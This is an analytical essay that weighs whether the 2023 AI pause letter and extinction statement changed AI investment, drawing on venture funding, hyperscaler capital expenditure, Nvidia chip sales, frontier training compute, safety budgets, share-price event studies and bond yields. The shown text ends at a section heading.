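The growth since then has been very uneven. Investors put in $344.7 billion in 2025, of which $170.9 billion went to generative AI companies. Twenty-eight deals exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 the year before. American companies received $285.9 billion and British ones $5.9 billion. Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that leading on safety would bring Britain investment. Britain ranked third in 2025, behind the United States and China, but it also ranks third in total investment since 2013, so its 2025 rank is poor evidence that the summit attracted money or drove it away.

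### Data centres

The largest sums went into capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and their chips. Charles Fitzgerald has tracked this spending for ten years on the blog Platformonomics, using the results of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts the four companies' spending at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. In *Follow the CAPEX*, his scoreboard for the third quarter of 2026, Fitzgerald (2026) put spending in that quarter alone at more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the whole of 2026 totalled $720 billion to $740 billion, and he thought a trillion dollars likely in 2027.

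Not all of this spending is on AI, since Amazon's figure includes warehouses and lorries. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* attributed roughly three quarters of the year's spending by the four companies and Oracle to AI infrastructure.

Capital expenditure figures also depend on definitions. For Microsoft in 2025, Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives $83.1 billion and Platformonomics gives $118 billion. Much of the gap comes from finance leases, a way of buying servers on credit that many counts leave out. The discrepancy for Google is larger and looks like a mistake. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 capital expenditure at more than $150 billion, whereas the other two sources both give about $91.5 billion.

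For the two statements, the year that matters most is 2023, when the four companies moved in different directions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud business (AWS) | Fell | Doubled | +81% |
| Google | Roughly flat | +63% | +74% |
| Meta | Fell | +40% | +84% |
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% |

There is no sign that the companies closest to the warnings were more cautious in their spending, though four companies are far too few for a statistical test. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, increased its spending the most. Google, whose AI chief signed, held its spending roughly steady. Nobody from Meta signed, and Meta cut its spending. By 2025 all four companies were increasing their spending by more than half in a year.

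Platformonomics has a more mundane explanation for 2023. Microsoft saw the importance of ChatGPT first because of its partnership with OpenAI, while Meta was still redirecting its plans towards AI. Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to speed up construction noticeably, even though it already ran data centres around the world. With delays that long, much of the spending in 2023 must have followed from decisions made before the pause letter. Any effect of the letter on data centres would have appeared mainly in 2024, when spending rose at all four companies.

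Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, calculates in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* that the capital expenditure of five companies, the same four and Oracle, has grown by 70 per cent a year since GPT-4 came out. This widely quoted figure covers roughly the period since the pause letter, but Epoch AI fitted its curve only to figures from the second quarter of 2023 onwards. Without an earlier trend for comparison, the figure cannot show whether spending growth changed that spring, so it is not evidence that the letter failed or backfired.

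The source of the money has also changed. In 2023 these companies could pay for data centres out of profits, so worried outside investors had little power to stop them. Epoch AI found that the companies' capital expenditure was growing about three times as fast as the cash from their operations, and expected it to exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in, according to Fitzgerald. Companies that have to borrow must persuade lenders, so a warning like those of 2023 could affect spending more today than it could have then.

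The companies attribute the spending to customer demand. Amazon's executives told investors in October 2026 that customers who buy AI services also buy more of its ordinary computing. Neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence that quarter, according to a tally kept by Fitzgerald. Executives can hold beliefs that they leave out of a results announcement, however, and these remarks came more than three years after the 2023 statements.

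### Chip sales before and after spring 2023

Chip sales are the most useful series for testing whether the statements deterred investment, because quarterly estimates exist from 2022 onwards. In its October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, the year of the statements, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It attributed the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100 chip. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

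Epoch AI also publishes the underlying estimates for each type of chip. Multiplying the number of Nvidia chips sold by the price Epoch AI assumes for each type gives a rough figure for spending. In the first quarter of 2023, for example, Nvidia sold about 56,500 H100s at an assumed $25,000 each, or $1.41 billion, and three other types bring the total to $2.69 billion. The last column shows these chips' combined computing power as the equivalent number of H100s.

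| Quarter | Spending on Nvidia AI chips | Computing power (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | $2.72bn | 71,000 |
| Q3 2022 | $2.74bn | 74,000 |
| Q4 2022 | $2.51bn | 77,000 |
| Q1 2023 | $2.69bn | 92,000 |
| Q2 2023 | $5.83bn | 212,000 |
| Q3 2023 | $9.19bn | 343,000 |
| Q4 2023 | $11.44bn | 450,000 |

Newspapers reported the pause letter two days before the end of the first quarter of 2023, so the first four rows are the period before the warnings. Spending in those quarters was flat, with an average of $2.66 billion and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about $0.10 billion. If nothing had changed, the next quarter should have fallen, with 95 per cent probability, within

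2.66 ± 3.18 × 0.104 × √(1 + ¼) = 2.66 ± 0.37

or between about $2.3 billion and $3.0 billion. The factor 3.18 is large because four quarters are very few from which to judge normal variation. On this test, spending would have had to fall by about 14 per cent, to below $2.3 billion, before anyone could reasonably suspect a deterrent.

An apparent drop of 14 per cent could be an error in the estimates, because Epoch AI's range for H100s sold in the first quarter runs from about 48,000 to 67,000. A fall of a quarter or more would have been hard to dismiss as an error, but spending more than doubled.

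This rules out a deterrent strong enough to stop the build-out. To hold spending in the last quarter of 2023 at its earlier average, the warnings would have had to cancel 77 per cent of the purchases buyers made. But the test has a serious weakness: it assumes that spending would have stayed flat without the statements. Spending would very likely have risen anyway because of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100.

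Buyers spent $5.83 billion in the second quarter of 2023, but this figure does not show whether the warnings raised or lowered spending, because what buyers would have spent without them is unknown. If buyers would have spent $7 billion, the warnings cut spending by 17 per cent, even though spending doubled. If they would have spent $5 billion, the warnings raised spending by 17 per cent.

The warnings could plausibly have slowed investment growth or sped it up. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a board that had just read the letter's call for a government moratorium might have put one off. Some critics argued that the warnings advertised AI, and if so, they would have sped growth up. Both effects could have happened at once and partly cancelled out.

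Chip sales can also hide deterrence. When customers are waiting for a new chip and one is deterred from buying, the next in line takes that place and the seller's revenue stays the same. Deliveries also lag orders, so a buyer who received a chip in May could have ordered it before the letter.

### Models larger than GPT-4

The limit at GPT-4 is the only demand in the pause letter that is easy to check with numbers. The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring it by training compute, which Epoch AI estimates was about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.

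By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Its estimates for 14 of them are higher than its estimate for GPT-4. These 14 include Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and GPT-4 Turbo, whose estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ is too close to GPT-4's to tell which model used more. Another eight of the 33, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, but several of them very probably used more operations than GPT-4 too.

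The count of 14 is approximate, because developers seldom publish their training compute and Epoch AI infers some of the figures from models' test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, might therefore have used less compute than GPT-4. Grok-3 clearly used more, at about 22 times GPT-4's compute. It came from xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had signed the pause letter.

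The first model trained with clearly more compute than GPT-4 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which used about 2.4 times as much. Human Progress, a website about long-run trends, dates the model to 2023, and Google announced it that December, a little over eight months after the letter made the news. A six-month pause starting on 29 March would have ended in late September. No developer released a model trained with clearly more compute than GPT-4 during those six months, which might look like compliance.

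There was almost certainly no pause in training. The letter was about training, which comes well before release. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4 (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*), and developers then spend time on testing. A larger model that Google announced in early December was therefore very probably in training before the end of September.

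OpenAI came closer to doing what the letter asked, though apparently not because of it. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. OpenAI did not announce GPT-5 until August 2025. But Altman was correcting the letter's account of OpenAI's existing plans, which he did not present as a concession, and he gave outsiders no way to check his claim. The timing of GPT-5 is also a poor guide to whether OpenAI did what the letter asked, because the company had already released GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, both of which Epoch AI puts above GPT-4.

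The longer trend contains no visible delay either. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. At fivefold growth, the largest model by then should have used

2.1 × 10²⁵ × 5^(23/12) ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁶

operations, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3. The match is partly luck. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth, and that allows anything from 3.0 to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The trend also covers the years after the letter, so a slight slowdown would already be part of it. Still, a pause of six months at this rate would have left the largest model at less than half the predicted size, unless the labs had caught up afterwards.

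Grok-3 was also the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). That was the general reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump had repealed the month before Grok-3's release. xAI may have had to report the model to the government during training, but no known model above the threshold was released while the order was in force. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

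Training runs on the scale that worried the signatories have since become routine. Lee calculated that by December 2025, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote that the companies had not paused and that "If anything they have sped up". He thought the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned, and that regulation had progressed but "the technology has advanced faster". He was right that there had been no pause. His claim about speed fitted chip purchases and Microsoft's spending better than the other figures for 2023, when private investment fell and AWS and Meta cut back. Spending did not rise at all four companies until the year after he wrote.

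Aguirre did not claim that the letter had slowed anyone down, though the institute had reason to look for such an effect. He concluded that the companies were committed mainly to speed and competitive advantage, and that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". He also repeated the letter's call for public funding of technical safety research.

### Safety budgets beside AI spending

Britain funded the largest public body for AI safety. It gave £100 million (about $127 million) to the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute, around ten times the budget of the American institute, according to TIME. The table lists both budgets with other commitments from 2023 and early 2024.

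| Money | Amount | Main purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British budget for computing power | £900m | Building and using AI | Before both statements |
| British taskforce, later the institute | £100m | At first British AI models, then testing | Between the two statements |
| American safety institute | Up to $10m | Testing and standards | After both |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures grants to RAND and Horizon, without biosecurity | About $28m | Policy research and staff | From April 2023 |
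| Pledge by ten American philanthropies | More than $200m | AI's present harms | After both |
| Private investment in AI, 2023 | $104.3bn | Building and selling AI | Whole year |

The two institutes and the grants to RAND and Horizon add up to about $165 million, or roughly one dollar for every $630 of private investment in 2023. Adding the philanthropies' pledge, which was for problems such as bias rather than extinction, brings the total to about $365 million, or 0.35 per cent of private investment. A full count of safety grants to universities and non-profits would be higher, but safety money from governments and charities would have had to exceed $1 billion to reach even 1 per cent of private investment that year.

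This comparison leaves out what AI companies spend on safety, which may be more than everything the governments spent. Stanford HAI groups governance with infrastructure, models and research, which together attracted $143.2 billion in 2025, so its figures don't show how much went to making AI safer.

The ratio is also a poor guide to whether the institutes had enough money, because testing a model costs far less than building one. British testers worked through a chat interface and did not need a data centre like the one Amazon and Anthropic use at New Carlisle, whose capital cost Epoch AI estimates at $35 billion. The ratio is more useful for measuring how far political attention moved money, and by that measure the effect was tiny. In the third quarter of 2026, the four large companies spent the equivalent of the British institute's £100 million about every 80 minutes.

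Spending by the labs whose leaders signed the extinction statement has grown just as quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Someone can consistently think a technology is dangerous and want to be among those who build it, so signing the statement was not a promise to spend less.

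### Whether the safety money was new

Britain committed £100 million of new money to AI in April 2023, but the money became mainly safety funding only later. If the warnings contributed to that change, they helped move up to £100 million of public money from building AI to examining it. This is the strongest candidate in the spending record for an effect on where money went, but it is doubtful because the heads of the labs were already briefing ministers privately on the dangers.

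The American institute's $10 million was new money and came after both statements, but it was a very small sum. The grants to RAND and Horizon were also new money in 2023, though ChatGPT is as plausible a cause as the statements.

Public funding for AI safety can also lose ground to private investment in AI even if no government cuts it. That investment more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, so a safety budget that stayed the same would have shrunk by more than two thirds relative to it.

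### Public money for building AI

Governments have put large sums into building AI, but this spending began before the warnings. Britain's £900 million for computing power came before both statements. In China, state-run investment funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI, and nearly all of that period came before the warnings. The warnings therefore don't appear to have started the government competition to build AI that critics who saw them as advertising expected.

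Later commitments are harder to judge. In October 2023 Sunak warned of extinction and promoted a supercomputer in the same speech. Attention to the danger may have made the supercomputer easier to defend, but the money for computing came before that attention.

In March 2025, soon after the success of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies, about a thousand times the British institute's original budget. No evidence links the fund to two open letters by American non-profits. Stargate, the largest American project of that year, was a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The venture planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in data centres by 2029. It is sometimes mistaken for a subsidy because its backers announced it at the White House.

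Public spending has given Britain only a small role in AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all once leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI computing, which large American companies dominate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. This growth fits the prediction, made by those who thought the warnings served the leading companies, that such companies would gain most. But data centres at this scale cost tens of billions of dollars each, and few other companies could have afforded them even without the statements.

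## Whether the warnings attracted investors

Better products alone could explain all of this spending, so a claim that the warnings attracted money needs evidence of what investors were thinking. Some critics say that a warning of extinction works as an advertisement, because a product that could end humanity must be very powerful. Others say that the warnings helped the leading AI companies ask for rules that would shut out rivals. If either group is right, the warnings should have affected share prices, bond yields or which companies investors chose to fund.

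### Danger as a selling point

Three days after the extinction statement came out, Matteo Wong wrote in the Atlantic that the warnings were a decoy. Bristow and colleagues say talk of extinction could help a company because it makes the technology sound sophisticated, makes a job there sound important, and "encourages investment" by supporting the view that AI will be extremely powerful. Their only source for the effect on investment is the Nature editorial of June 2023, which contained no figures.

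A warning about extinction could, in principle, attract investors. Suppose an investor thinks a company is worth V if things go well, and puts the chance of a catastrophe that makes its shares worthless at p. The shares are then worth (1 − p)V. A warning that raises p from zero to 5 per cent reduces their value by 5 per cent. But if the warning also persuades the investor that the technology is more capable, V only has to rise by 5.3 per cent (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.053) to make up the loss, and a warning could easily have that effect. It could also lower V if the investor expects governments to respond with strict rules.

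A warning might also raise share prices without making anyone more optimistic. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that people who fear losing out to AI buy AI shares as partial insurance, since the shares should do well if AI reduces their owners' other income. Extinction risk makes this insurance less valuable, because the owners would not survive to use the money. If this is right, the 2023 pause letter gave readers a reason to buy AI shares by raising concerns about economic disruption, while the extinction statement of the same year weakened that reason.

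Kayser-Bril (2026) repeats the charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comparing the AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with possible future risks. The comparison is weaker than it looks as an account of 2023, because the cigarette executives planned their strategy together, whereas David Krueger, an academic then at Cambridge, had the idea for the one-sentence statement on extinction, and a non-profit organisation collected the signatures. The heads of the labs may still have been happy to sign for commercial reasons.

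### Rules that keep out rivals

The best-known version of the second charge came from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a week after the extinction statement. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrowed an economists' story about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers supported it because they made a fortune selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists are those who really believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors.

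Andreessen thought the bootleggers, who support regulation because they profit from it, usually win. His example was the banking reform of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were too big to fail but left them much larger. He also suspected some of the sincere believers of boasting, and quoted the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer's regrets about the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

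TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* applies the argument to the lab leaders who signed the extinction statement, suggesting that they may not have meant to block competition but could hardly be upset if that happened, since large companies have compliance departments and small ones do not. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought people worried about doom might be unintentionally helping big technology firms.

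Sam Altman appeared to want such rules. Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, he told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license the most powerful models. But no such rules took effect in 2023. President Biden's executive order required no licences, and its reporting duty applied only to training runs far beyond the means of a start-up. Britain passed no AI law. Investors may have bet that future rules would protect the leading labs, but they could not yet have been profiting from that protection.

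According to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought the binding safety rules that California's legislature proposed in 2024. Their opposition is evidence against the idea that the companies wanted regulation for its own sake. It is weaker evidence against the bootlegger theory, because a company could want a federal licence that its rivals would struggle to get and still oppose a state law that would mostly constrain the company itself.

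### Executives and investors who rejected the warnings

Many of the signatories were academics with nothing to sell, which answers both charges as far as their motives are concerned. It doesn't show how investors reacted, though, because a professor's warning could advertise AI just as well as an executive's.

Obsolete makes a better argument in reply, that if talk of extinction sold AI, the people with the most to sell would be expected to use it, but most of them dismissed the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid in 2016, and was still playing it down in 2024. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after the release of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker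 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Among the current heads of the largest technology companies, only Elon Musk said plainly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. However, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

This reply is weak because a giant company and a young lab want different things from investors. Microsoft and Meta had profitable businesses that regulation could damage, and they did not need dramatic warnings to raise money, but a lab with few customers might. Altman's record fits that pattern well. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence did not mention extinction.

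Obsolete attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the company grew, but says Altman may simply have changed his mind. Either way, OpenAI had little need to use the extinction statement to attract investors, because Microsoft had already made a multibillion-dollar investment in the company four months earlier.

Marc Andreessen is the clearest case of an investor who treated the warnings as a threat. He told the Stratechery podcast that he wrote his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023). In a passage on "bizarre and extreme restrictions", he linked to a New York Times article of 29 March, the day newspapers reported the pause letter. An investor who thought the warnings were good for AI investments would have had little reason to write 7,000 words against them. But his firm backs start-ups,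 which would suffer most from rules written for the leading labs, so his opposition also fits the bootlegger theory.

In a later discussion, a16z's *American Dynamism*, he again argues that many of the biggest obstacles to progress are institutional and come from regulation and policy. In 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

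### What share prices can show

An event study compares what a share did around an announcement with what it would normally have done. The researcher takes several months of earlier prices and estimates how the share moves with the market as a whole:

Rₜ = α + βMₜ + eₜ

Here Rₜ is the share's return on day t and Mₜ is the market's return. α is the share's usual drift, β measures how strongly it follows the market, and eₜ is everything else. The abnormal return on the day of the announcement is the actual return minus (α + βMₜ). If it is much larger than eₜ is on an ordinary day, the announcement probably contributed to it, provided no other important news came out at the same time.

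Nobody appears to have published an event study of either 2023 statement. A rough calculation for Nvidia suggests what such a study might find. The table uses zero drift and a β of 1.7, a round figure for a share that moves more than the market.

| Trading day in 2023 | News | Nvidia shares | S&P 500 index | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Press reports the pause letter | +2.2% | +1.4% | −0.2% |
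| 25 May | First trading after Nvidia's results | +24.4% | +0.9% | +22.9% |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | +3.0% | 0.0% | +3.0% |

If Nvidia's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 2.5 per cent, a one-day movement must exceed 4.9 per cent (1.96 × 2.5) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The movements after the two statements were far smaller than that. The market's reaction to Nvidia's own sales forecast was about nine standard deviations.

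Nvidia's 3 per cent rise on 30 May is consistent with the advertising argument. But investors were still reacting to the forecast the company had issued six days earlier, and the same rise took its value to a trillion dollars. American markets had also been closed for a long weekend, during which President Biden and Republican leaders agreed to raise the federal debt limit. Tuesday's prices therefore reflected four days of news, of which the extinction statement was probably a minor part.

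The pause letter is slightly easier to interpret. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had said little in response a day after the letter made the news. Investors who expected the labs to ignore it had no reason to sell shares in the labs' suppliers. Nvidia's abnormal return of about zero is consistent with that expectation, but also with investors' hopes and fears cancelling out.

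Comparing many companies would be more informative than looking at one. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied how the market responded when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, two days after the pause letter made the news. They could not accurately estimate how Italian shares as a whole would have performed without the ban, so they compared companies with more and less exposure to generative AI. The same method would suit the letter. If the letter advertised AI, shares in companies that sell AI should have outperformed shares in companies that do not. But the Italian ban would affect the same companies, so a comparison that ran for more than two days could not separate its effect from the letter's.

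Investors reacted to some AI news that spring. Marcin Pietrzak examined 59 reports mentioning ChatGPT that American companies filed between January and May 2023, and found unusual share-price movements on the same day or the next after 23 of them, according to Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices*. Chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5 per cent threshold. These reports described what a particular company was doing with ChatGPT, which investors can price far more easily than a general warning about the fate of humanity.

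Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into topics and matched the topics to a standard list of AI dangers. She then tested whether shares sensitive to news about each danger earned different returns. Only the category labelled misinformation had a reliable effect. After adjustment for the usual market factors, the shares most sensitive to news in that category earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than the least sensitive, or 6 to 7 per cent a year.

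The label is misleading, because the peaks in this category came mainly from news about policy, such as the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the category as a measure of how clear the policy outlook was. The category for failures of AI safety, the closest to the two warnings, did not produce a usable series, so she could not test whether share prices reflected it. Her results leave open the possibility that the warnings influenced policy and that the policy news then moved share prices, but they contain no evidence that investors responded to talk of extinction itself.

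In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined market prices around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model, and compared them with prices around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly behaved as they did around the random dates. If 30 product releases did not clearly move Nvidia's shares, the same method is very unlikely to detect an effect from two open letters, even if they had one.

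### Extinction and interest rates

Another reason share prices are a poor test is that hope of faster growth may raise them while fear of extinction should lower them. A small movement could mean a small reaction or two large ones in opposite directions. Some economists have therefore turned to interest rates.

Someone who lends a pound for a year gives up what it would buy today and gets 1 + r pounds back, if anyone is still alive to be paid. The interest rate r, measured after inflation, has to make up for the lender's impatience and for the chance of extinction. It also has to make up for growth, because an extra pound is worth less to people who expect to be richer. In the simplest model, these add up approximately to

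r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1 per cent, growth at 1 per cent and γ at 1, the interest rate is 2 per cent if nobody expects extinction. If everyone comes to believe in a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, it rises to 3 per cent.

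If the risk of human extinction were 1 per cent a year, a bond that pays a single sum in 30 years would lose about a quarter of its price, because there would be a 26 per cent chance that humanity is gone before the bond pays out.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post in January 2023, before either statement. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. In the academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), they calculate that growth of 30 per cent a year would push the real interest rate to about 31 per cent. Using inflation-linked bonds and long-term forecasts from many countries, they found that expectations of higher growth go with higher real interest rates. For extinction risk, they had to rely on theory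 and on research into how the risk of death affects saving.

By this argument, expecting either growth or extinction raises interest rates, so investors should have become less willing to lend for 30 years whether they read the extinction statement as a warning or as an advertisement. A jump in long-term rates after 30 May 2023 would have shown that the statement persuaded investors that AI was very powerful, but not whether they were frightened or excited.

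The statement was never likely to raise long-term bond yields enough to notice. If it had raised investors' average estimate of δ by a tenth of a percentage point, which would be a lot for one sentence, yields should have risen by about the same amount. They often move that much in a day for other reasons.

Andrews and Farboodi found movements of roughly this size around model releases by combining all 30 dates. On average, yields on long-term American government bonds fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To judge whether each release signaled faster or slower AI progress, they checked whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had changed their expected date for general AI. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected it sooner. If investors shared the signatories' view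 that faster progress brings extinction closer, yields should have risen around those releases.

In the simplest model, a fall in yields means that investors expected slower growth or thought an extreme outcome (extinction or a world of unlimited plenty) had become less likely. The average release would correspond to a drop of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of such an outcome. Over 30 releases that adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9 per cent a year. Hardly anyone in finance was talking about odds that high in late 2022. Andrews and Farboodi call the implied changes large and the assumptions restrictive.

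They also checked whether changing beliefs about extinction could be the whole explanation. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless if nobody survived, so the chance of extinction cancels out when one price is divided by the other. Around model releases, this ratio moved for longer-dated bonds, so something besides beliefs about extinction must also have been changing, perhaps expectations of inflation.

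Other economists doubt that the simple model applies. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca builds a model with different kinds of households, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent but the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields are bad news about growth. Its contributors include Howard Kung, who has argued elsewhere that good news about AI improves the American government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren reports the puzzling result that yields fell around the release of models that companies kept private but rose around the release of models that anyone could download.

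Yields can't establish how investors interpreted the 2023 statements, because there is so little agreement about which way yields should move. The dates are also a problem, because the pause letter made the news 11 trading days after GPT-4's release, and the extinction statement came out 28 trading days before Anthropic released Claude 2. Both fall within the 30-day windows that Andrews and Farboodi used around those releases, so their method would count any reaction to the warnings as a reaction to the models.

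### Companies founded on safety

Markets may be too noisy to show a reaction, but individual investors still chose which companies to back. If the warnings made a reputation for safety more valuable, Anthropic was the obvious beneficiary, because its founders had left OpenAI and presented their company as the more careful one.

Anthropic was raising money on that reputation well before 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who later signed both statements, led a $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and at the time a prominent effective altruist, led a $580 million round in 2022. Both men had long been publicly concerned about existential risks, including AI. They are the best examples of investors for whom the danger was plausibly part of the attraction, but their concern predated the 2023 statements.

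Anthropic's next round was smaller, at $450 million. The company announced it on 23 May 2023, eight weeks after the pause letter made the news and a week before the extinction statement. The letter could have influenced the investors, but by then ChatGPT had given technology investors a reason to want a stake in one of the few companies able to compete with OpenAI.

In September, Amazon agreed to invest a much larger sum in Anthropic, up to $4 billion. The terms look like an ordinary commercial deal, since Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's cloud and AI chips. Amazon's leaders do not seem to have invested to guard against catastrophe either. That December, Jeff Bezos, the company's chairman, said AI tools were much more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Addressing shareholders the following April, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, praised the benefits of generative AI and did not mention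 extinction, as Obsolete noted.

Safe Superintelligence is a purer test, because it planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a signatory of the extinction statement, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, and it raised $1 billion within three months. Its investors were betting that superintelligence is possible, which is the belief that extinction warnings supposedly promote. But they were also betting on Sutskever, who had helped make several of the field's most important advances.

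Andreessen Horowitz was one of those investors, although its co-founder Marc Andreessen had called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". The firm's investment in Safe Superintelligence suggests that investors can back a company founded because of the danger without believing in the danger themselves.

Elon Musk signed the pause letter while he was preparing to compete with the labs it addressed. He registered his company xAI on 9 March 2023, almost three weeks before newspapers reported the letter, so the letter cannot have given him the idea for the company, which he announced in July. His motives for signing look mixed, because a six-month halt at OpenAI would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

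GZERO Media's *OK, Doomer* (2023) observed that Musk had "long played it both ways". In his November interview with Rishi Sunak, he warned that AI could be the most destructive force in history. xAI gave its first model to a group of testers that weekend. The company raised $6 billion in May 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz was again among the investors. Musk's record with Tesla and SpaceX is a more obvious reason for the investors' confidence than his signature on the letter.

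The evidence that the statements influenced any of these rounds is circumstantial. It is stronger for an effect on which company investors chose than on how much they invested. Large customers and governments that had begun to worry about AI had a reason to prefer a supplier with a reputation for caution, which would make Anthropic a more attractive investment than an equally capable rival. Total private investment in AI still fell slightly in 2023. Money that went to Anthropic instead of another lab for this reason would not have slowed the development of larger models, because Anthropic was also training them.

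## Later governments and later warnings

If the 2023 statements had a lasting effect on government priorities, that effect should have continued under new leaders. Rishi Sunak and President Biden had both left office by early 2025. Their successors dropped much of what they had set up, but in 2026 the British and American governments still had staff testing AI models before release.

### What Trump kept

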